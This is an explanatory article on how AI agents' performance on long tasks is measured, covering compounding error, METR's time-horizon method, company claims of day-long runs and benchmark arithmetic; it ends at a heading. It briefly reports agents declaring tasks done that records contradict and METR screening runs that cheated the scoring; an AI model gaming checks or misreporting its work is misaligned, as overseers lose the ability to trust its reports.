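# Measuring how well AI agents handle long tasks, and why small tests cannot settle it

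## What is a long task, and why do agents fail on long ones?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combined with software that lets it act in steps. The model reads an instruction and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it stops or reaches a set limit. Engineers call this software the scaffold or harness, and it also supplies the model's tools, memory and standing instructions. Companies sell agents to write software and handle office work, and often compare them by the length of the job they can finish without help. This comparison is difficult, partly because "long" has several meanings and partly because researchers still disagree about why agents do worse on longer tasks.

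### Runs and scores

A test uses a task suite, which is a set of tasks, and produces runs, each of which is one agent's attempt at one task. METR, a research organisation, describes a typical procedure on the page where it publishes its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR combines a model with a scaffold, starts six independent runs at every task, and lets each run continue up to a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Each result therefore applies to the model and scaffold together, because the same model in another scaffold is a different agent.

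Someone then has to decide whether the run succeeded, and the agent's closing message is poor evidence. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that grades the records an agent leaves behind rather than its account of them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a suite of 300 tasks on desktop, phone and web, gives examples of errors that such grading catches. In a banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel app, an agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left another out.

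Under pass-or-fail scoring, both runs fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands, gives partial credit for subtasks because a pass or fail on a long task doesn't show how far the agent got. But partial credit can hide how often the finished product doesn't fully work. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) tested nine models for Replit, a company whose agent builds software for people who do not write code. The test has 17 web products that grow through 241 successive feature requests, and a build passes only if it passes all of its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. The 65% figure should matter more to a customer, though partial credit is more useful to an engineer comparing two weak models that never finish anything.

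Results also vary from one run to the next, so testers often run each task several times and summarise the results. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, each averaged over tasks. Pass@k suits work where a person can check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits work that nobody checks. For example, if an agent solves one task in 90% of runs and another in 50%, its pass@1 over the two tasks is 70%, its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 43%. ThinkingBox measures pass^k for k as high as 20.

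### Four measures of length

Human time is how long a skilled person takes, or would probably take, to complete a task. METR uses it to define an agent's "time horizon", which is the human time of tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions.

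The number of steps depends on how the agent divides its work. An agent that puts twenty commands in one script takes one step, while an agent that runs them one at a time takes twenty. The number of tokens depends on how much reasoning the model writes out and how much earlier text the scaffold feeds back to it. The time the agent takes depends on the speed of the computers that serve the model, which is why METR does not report it.

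These measures can rank the same tasks in different orders. *The Agent Board* (2026), a paper on coordinating long-running agents, reports that runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench average 239 rounds of action, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes. *AgencyBench* (2026) groups 138 tasks into 32 scenarios, each of which needs on average 90 tool calls, 1 million tokens and hours of execution. The terminal tasks use nearly ten times as many tokens but seem to take less time. None of these figures converts into the time a person would need.

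Volume alone does not make a task long either. On METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or copies of a model, could take one each. A search through ten million words can be split up in the same way. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. In such a task, later work depends on earlier work, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

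### Compounding error

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happens at the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. The table applies this formula to three illustrative agents.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% | 69 |
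| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 22% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 693 |

On a ten-step test, the agents at 99% and 99.5% look much alike, but over 300 steps the second succeeds more than four times as often. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to get the last column: success falls to a rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50% and a p close to 1, that is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. The paper argues that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing. This argument is useful to a company with a new model, which can present a gain of half a percentage point, too small to notice in a demonstration, as a large advantage on the work that customers most want to hand over.

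The formula holds for any set of parts that must all work, and we can roughly check it against Catasta's results. The 544 test plans average 32 per product. At a 98% pass rate per plan, the formula predicts that 0.98^32, or 52%, of builds will fully work, compared with the best observed rate of 65%. This is weak evidence, because products differ in size, the 98% and the 65% may belong to different models, and failures that cluster in a few builds leave more of the others intact. Still, the formula makes one of Catasta's findings less surprising. Across three releases of one model family, pass@1 on the public products rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent test plans per product, a rise from 90% to 98% in the pass rate on each plan would be enough to produce that increase.

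### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) instead measures a task by how long it would take a human. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, however much of the task it has already completed. The probability of success then decays exponentially with task length, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, T. A task of length t succeeds with probability 0.5^(t/T). Doubling the length squares the probability, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

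If an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is its 50% horizon, we can calculate its horizon at any other success rate. Setting 0.5^(t/T) equal to 0.8 gives t = T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322T, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds.

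Ord compared the half-life model with METR's results on 170 tasks. The best agent there, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. Across agents, the model's exponential curve fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. However, Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison.

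People's results did not fit a constant failure rate. In the same data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) One explanation Ord offers is that people are better at correcting subtasks that went wrong earlier.

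### Why steps are not independent

The formula p^n assumes that every mistake is fatal, but an agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. Suppose an agent errs at 5% of steps. If every error were fatal, it would complete a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong, and it completes the task 61% of the time. For long tasks, p should therefore be the chance that a step is either done correctly or later repaired, which a test of single steps with no chance to go back doesn't measure. An agent can also repair only the errors it notices, and it may miss those that don't cause a crash, such as a transfer submitted twice that looks like two successful transfers.

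One might expect frequent repair to make failure less likely as a task goes on, and for a time the data seemed to show this. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the constant failure rate after reanalysing METR's data with an added exponent, k. Success at length t becomes 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, those values give agents a 9% chance of success and people 22%, while the half-life model gives both 0.4%. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the revised curve predicts lower success than the half-life model. A rival curve that fits slightly better makes the 99% horizon about twenty times longer, and Ord concludes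 that horizons at that reliability are deeply uncertain.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of fifteen minutes. Averaged over both kinds, success is 50% at one hour and 44% at two hours, where a single constant rate would give 25%. The pooled curve flattens only because the agent succeeds at few of the hard tasks at either length. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and it is realistic. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another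 third. Zhao also shows that neither of the two commonly used curves can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The exercise requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the exercise went on.

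Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. The experimenters separated these causes by rewriting the history that the model saw. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, and it dropped further when they planted more wrong answers. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of the planted errors. Earlier errors therefore made later ones more likely, at least in models that answer directly. "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer, kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

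They could also add far more numbers in a single turn at 80% accuracy: 2,176 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models. But Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that separate workers could each add part of such a sum, so it is hardly a long task by METR's definition.

Steps can also become harder because the task around them is longer, even when the agent has made no earlier mistake. The half-life model assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent on chains of small calculations, each of which uses the previous result. Each 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a shorter chain. Across 100 chains with eight runs at each length, the model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) on the short version and 573 of 800 (72%) on the long one. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first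 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. The largest part of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao set the second half of a long chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. These results undermine the half-life model's assumption, but the size of the effect may not carry over to agents at work, because both models are small open ones and the chains involve no tools.

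Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, point to one mechanism. When a prompt combines several tasks, models reason less about each, by about the same proportion. Easy tasks still get enough reasoning, but those that need a long chain of it get too little and fail. On Zhao's dependent chains, however, the amount of text per step rose as the chains got longer, so this cannot be the full explanation.

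Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap, which *LEAD* (2026) defines as the difference between a model's success rate on a composed task and the product of its success rates on the parts alone. The gap is zero if p^n holds. *LEAD* cites work from 2023 in which the gap did not shrink as models grew, though models have changed a great deal since.

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on work that resembles ordinary use. It has 32 everyday projects, collected from people of varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages of a project depend on decisions, computed values and files from earlier ones, and a run can take thousands of steps. Each project is scored on an average of 195 criteria. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a fuller one, but no combination of model and scaffold completed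 an entire project.

That last result follows almost directly from the subtask rates. If a project had only five subtasks (an illustrative number) and the agent completed each independently 38.5% of the time, it would finish the project less than 1% of the time. A more telling result is that agents did substantially better when Chua gave them some of the same subtasks on their own, under identical scoring criteria, than when they did those subtasks inside whole projects.

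The drop could come from early mistakes, since one wrong value can fail several later subtasks that the agent carries out competently, or from the agent working less well in the middle of a large project, as Zhao's models did. If inherited mistakes explain all of the drop, we can still predict the chance of finishing a project by testing its parts separately and multiplying the success rates, because a project with no early mistakes has none to pass on. If the agent works less well inside the project, this method overestimates the chance of finishing.

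## What is claimed about agents on long tasks?

Most public claims about agents on long tasks take one of four forms. A company reports that its agent worked unattended for some number of hours, or that it beat its rivals on a benchmark (a published task suite) of long tasks. An evaluator, usually METR, reports a longer time horizon. In 2026, OpenAI and Google also began to publish how well agents do long work for their own staff. Three of these claims use hours, but they measure different things. Claims about unattended work use the time the agent ran. Time horizons mostly use the measured time people took, and the companies' internal figures use estimates of how long a person would take.

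### Hours worked unattended

In its September 2025 launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic wrote that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The post also quotes a customer who credits the model with 30 or more hours of autonomous coding. Anthropic doesn't identify the tasks behind its 30-hour claim or give the number of attempts there. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, also pointed out the lack of specifics about the tasks. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the agent built an entire software application with minimal oversight. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* adds that it wrote about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had completed the task.

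OpenAI made a similar claim two months later in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). The company wrote that it had seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, and that the model will "ultimately deliver a successful result". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* noted that OpenAI shared no details of these workloads either.

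A company's claim that its agent completed a long task is literally true if one run succeeded. Readers can't work out a success rate from it, because nobody outside the company knows how many runs failed. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent completes a day-long project in 5% of attempts. A company that tries twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one success to describe in its launch post.

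Running time is also a poor measure of work done. If a line of code takes ten tokens and a model writes 50 tokens a second (again illustrative figures), it can generate 11,000 lines in about 37 minutes. The rest of the 30 hours presumably went on reasoning, rewriting, running tests and waiting for programs to finish, and we can't tell how much of that time a better agent would have saved. An agent that finished the same application in ten hours would be more useful, even though its running time would sound less impressive.

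Part of the gain also comes from the scaffold. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) compared Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours with seven for Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier. But Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 with a memory tool and a way of removing old text from the model's input, which it said let agents "run even longer". OpenAI credits a process called compaction, in which the agent shortens its history when the session nears the limit of what the model can read at once, keeps the most important parts and carries on. Without a method like these, a run ends when it reaches that limit, however capable the model is.

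METR's horizons from the same months were far shorter than a day. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 that December with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, starts from the second figure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out between those two models. So the best agents of late 2025 could run for a day or more while succeeding only about half the time on software tasks that take a person a few hours.

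These figures are compatible, but they limit how we can interpret the longer ones. Since agents tend to finish tasks several times faster than people, a 24-hour run might correspond to 72 hours of human work. An agent with Opus 4.5's horizon would have about a 0.003% chance of succeeding at a task that long under the half-life model, and about a 3% chance under Ord's revised curve with an exponent of 0.6. Either the day-long runs were rare successes, or the work would have taken a person much less than 72 hours. Knowing the task and the number of attempts would help determine which.

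OpenAI's *The work now within reach* states that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent activity per person per day, and it measures how much the staff delegated, regardless of the results. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, also measures delegation. It reports that among individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the share who had requested at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. People are evidently more willing to request long work, which is some evidence that it is worthwhile, but the figure doesn't show whether the agents completed the tasks.

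### Scores on benchmarks of long tasks

Benchmark scores at least come from a known number of tasks. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 workflows in which an agent operates a computer as a person would. Each would take a person about 1.6 hours. At launch the best agent completed 20.6% of them, and results were worse on the longer workflows. A later leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.25%, and Opus 5 on a lower reasoning setting at 36.89%.

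The best score therefore more than doubled within months. The launch run and the later ones all allowed 500 steps per workflow, so a looser step limit doesn't explain the rise. The reasoning setting might explain some of it, since the two Opus 5 entries are more than seven points apart. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead many of Snorkel's other lists but are missing from the top three here, perhaps because nobody has run them, so even 44% may be out of date.

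The three percentages also don't fit a single attempt at each of 108 workflows. Passing 48 would give 44.44% and passing 47 would give 43.52%, so 44.33% is impossible, and so are the other two scores. The scores do match 43 out of 97 (44.33%), 42 out of 107 (39.25%) and 38 out of 103 (36.89%). The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard leaves some workflows out of each agent's total, perhaps because the run crashed. This is an inference from arithmetic alone, and another way of averaging could produce the same figures. If the explanation is right and the missing workflows were counted as failures, the scores would be 39.8%, 38.9% and 35.2%, and the leader's margin over Muse Spark would shrink from five percentage points to one workflow.

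OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compares two models at different reasoning settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it reports 77.9% for the new model at Extra High, a setting introduced with that release, and 73.7% for the previous model at High. The 4.2-point gain therefore combines the effects of a better model and more reasoning. OpenAI also recommends the Medium setting for most tasks, so most customers would not be using the configuration that produced the 77.9% score.

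The table shows what the two launch posts of late 2025 disclose about their main claims on coding and long work.

| Claim | Number of tasks | Runs per task | Interval | Scaffold and settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 works for more than 30 hours | No | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max works for more than 24 hours | No | No | No | Compaction only | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified | 500 | No | No | Compaction, reasoning setting | No |
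| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic lists its prices, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, but we can't calculate the cost of a 30-hour run without knowing how many tokens it used. People outside OpenAI maintain Terminal-Bench 2.0, so readers can look up its size, but not how many times OpenAI ran it.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to mention. Snorkel AI lists the top three entries on 18 current benchmarks. Nine models from five developers come first on at least one of them, so each of those developers can truthfully advertise a leading agent. Some of the leads are tiny. On a test of insurance underwriting, Grok 4.7 has 30.5%, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 has 30.4% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 30.0%, although Nemotron comes last of the 14 models in Snorkel's overall index. Claude Fable 5.1 leads that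 index with 23.62, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 23.61. A ranking of models can also really be a ranking of scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra passes 16 of 101 tasks (15.8%) that involve building financial models in spreadsheets when it runs inside Codex, but only 8 (7.9%) inside ChatGPT.

### Longer time horizons

A time horizon converts an agent's scores into a length of human work, so agents can be compared even after the old tasks have become too easy. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In that paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 horizons were growing much faster. In METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find a doubling time of about 3.6 months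 and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

These claims come with more evidence than the others. METR describes running each agent about a thousand times in total on more than a hundred tasks, searching for runs that cheated the scoring, and having people review the suspicious ones. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR also publishes warnings about its own numbers. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using, which is one reason for the new tasks. It doesn't promise to cover every model, and at one point the list of models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

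It is mostly people repeating METR's results who leave out the qualifications. METR's tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The people who set the times are skilled contractors new to the project, so a task that METR lists as two hours may take much less time for an employee who knows the code. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't show that an agent can take over three or four days of someone's job. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

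OSWorld 2.0 gives a rough idea of that range. If we treat every workflow as 1.6 hours long and apply the half-life model, a score of 20.6% corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes, and 44% to about 80 minutes. The conversion is crude because the workflows vary in length and the assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful. But even if it is wrong by a factor of three, agents that operate a desktop have a much shorter horizon than the best agents on METR's software tasks, so a claim about a model's time horizon is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work.

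### Long work inside the companies

The companies' internal figures come closest to what a customer wants to know, because they concern tasks that people needed done. The main source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

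OpenAI also gives a cost, which is rare. At its public prices, agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. These are totals for all work, so they don't give a cost per finished task.

The success rates are hard to interpret, partly because the human times are estimates. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. They may assign harder problems as they come to trust agents more, which would lower the success rate, or stop assigning the kinds of tasks that agents fail, which would raise it. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI update left out uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear (an illustrative split), such a chart would show 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%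 to 60%.

In that earlier update, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If the same proportion held in October, agents that finished 35% of such tasks alone would have finished more than 70% if people could step in when needed. The 35% is the relevant figure for a company that wants to employ fewer people, but the higher one may be for a researcher who is at the desk anyway. Human help probably matters most at the start, because researchers still choose what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents contributed to implementation and experiments but were still rarely used for high-level planning.

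Google is more cautious in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components are being automated with humans still involved.

### Naam's comparison with METR

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the two companies' figures to argue against the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares the companies' internal horizons at 80% success with what METR's trend implies for the same models, and finds the METR-based figures 33 times higher than OpenAI's and 41 times higher than Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the trend gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that real work is far messier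 than benchmarks and that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do.

Naam's figure of 12 minutes for the 80% horizon is believable. Ord's revised curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon T and the exponent k, and we can solve for both using OpenAI's two October success rates. If we place the bands at their midpoints of three and six hours, k is 0.44 and T is about 2.3 hours, which gives an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. Two points can't test the shape of a curve, but the agreement suggests that Naam's figure and OpenAI's published rates describe the same thing.

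METR's side of the comparison is weaker because nobody measured it. Naam's figures come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. The resulting horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is almost the same as the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report at 50% success, but an agent's 80% horizon should be much shorter than its 50% horizon. Under the half-life model it is about a third as long, and METR measured about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those ratios would give the best public models an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 9 hours.

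| Success rate | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, Naam's conversion | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| 80%, scaled down from METR's 50% figure | 7 to 9 hours | 12 minutes | 34 to 43 |
| 50% | 27 hours | 2.3 hours (fitted) | 12 |

If the conversion overstates the horizons of the matched models by the same factor, Naam's 33 falls to about 10. The last two rows of the table may also cover different models, since METR's 27 hours is for the best public model and OpenAI's researchers may have been using another. A large gap remains on any of these calculations, and its size depends heavily on the success rate.

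The gap is widest at 80% because some delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher may describe the job badly, or ask for an experiment that cannot work. METR designed its suite to have few such tasks. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible at any length (an illustrative figure) and the half-life model holds for the rest. The 80% horizon is then about an eleventh of the half-life instead of a third. If 20% are impossible, neither an agent nor a person could reach 80%, however short the tasks. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections in an addendum. The 50% horizon is safer for this comparison.

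Even there, the two sets of hours are not directly comparable. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code and would need a third of the time (again an illustrative figure), METR's 27 hours becomes 9 and the ratio falls from 12 to 4. The two also count success differently. OpenAI counts a task against the agent if a researcher steps in, even if the agent would have succeeded unaided, while METR lets each run continue to its limit and scores the result.

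Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The rates for March and October don't clearly support this. Fitted the same way, the March rates give a 50% horizon of about 37 minutes, compared with 2.3 hours in October. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's 3.6. The fitted 80% horizon doubled every 4.3 months. The March value is an extrapolation, since it lies well below the shortest band in the data, and Naam's argument covers a different period. But the published rates are at least compatible with performance on internal work improving about as fast as performance on METR's benchmark, from a much lower level.

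Naam is right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to an agent. METR makes the same point about its own chart, so the mistake is in the forecasts and headlines that ignore it. OpenAI could find out fairly cheaply how much of the remaining gap comes from messier work and how much from differences in how time is measured and results are scored. It would have to draw a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegate, pay outside engineers to do them while being timed, and have agents attempt the same tasks without human help.

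## How is a time horizon calculated, and what does it depend on?

METR calculates an agent's time horizon by comparing how long people take on each task in a suite with how often the agent succeeds at it. The result depends on which people METR timed, how it estimated the times it couldn't measure, and what shape of curve it fitted to the results. In 2026 METR staff and several outsiders redid the calculation with different choices. Some of these choices can halve or double an agent's horizon, but most barely change how fast horizons appear to grow.

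### From tasks to a horizon

The method needs tasks that range from trivial to very long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, and METR wrote 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds so that it could also measure weak early models. One of the easiest tasks asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a program to convert data from one format to another and must infer the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it rewrites a financial simulation to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

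METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times each attempt. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For example, if two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time.

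Agents attempt each task six to eight times, and METR records each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For the eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h/t)))

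Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p is the agent's predicted chance of success. Each agent has its own h, which is the 50% horizon, and its own b, the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^b. A computer finds the h and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 then counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times.

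Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate q as h × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/b). For 80%, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, halvings. That is about 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The table gives the same agent's predicted success at other task lengths.

| Human time of task | Predicted success |
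|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic because the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.54 to 0.69. Papers that use natural logarithms report slopes 1.44 times larger for the same curve. With a slope of 0.6, the curve declines more slowly for long tasks than the half-life model, which would give the same agent a 6% chance of completing a 64-hour task.

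METR measures growth by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. It estimates the uncertainty by drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data 10,000 times and recalculating the trend each time.

### What the number refers to

METR times skilled newcomers to measure how long tasks take. Its 2025 paper compared newcomers with the code's maintainers on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. The newcomers, who were contractors, took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

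If the same ratio held for other work, METR's 27-hour horizon would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours for a maintainer. The 50% horizon we fitted to OpenAI's internal success rates, about 2.3 hours, is within that range, so familiarity with the code could explain the entire gap between the two 50% horizons. This is only a possibility, because the ratio comes from few tasks and OpenAI may have had a less experienced person in mind when it estimated human times.

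METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks to measure how much horizons differ between kinds of work. Horizons on contest mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, similar to those on METR's own tasks. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

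The method doesn't work well for some kinds of work because human time doesn't predict which tasks an agent will fail. METR found little relation between human time and agent failure on questions about videos. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, gives another example in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026). On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success. A curve fitted to data like these still gives a horizon in hours, but the number means very little. Even where the fit is good, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used METR's method on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, recommends treating horizons as summaries of one benchmark. Horizons depend on the tasks and the human times,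 and the curve doesn't explain why an agent fails.

Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. The illustrative agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 98% on tasks of about 11 minutes, and that figure assumes the curve is right at a success rate where METR has too little data to check it. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to sort out.

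### From one hour to 27

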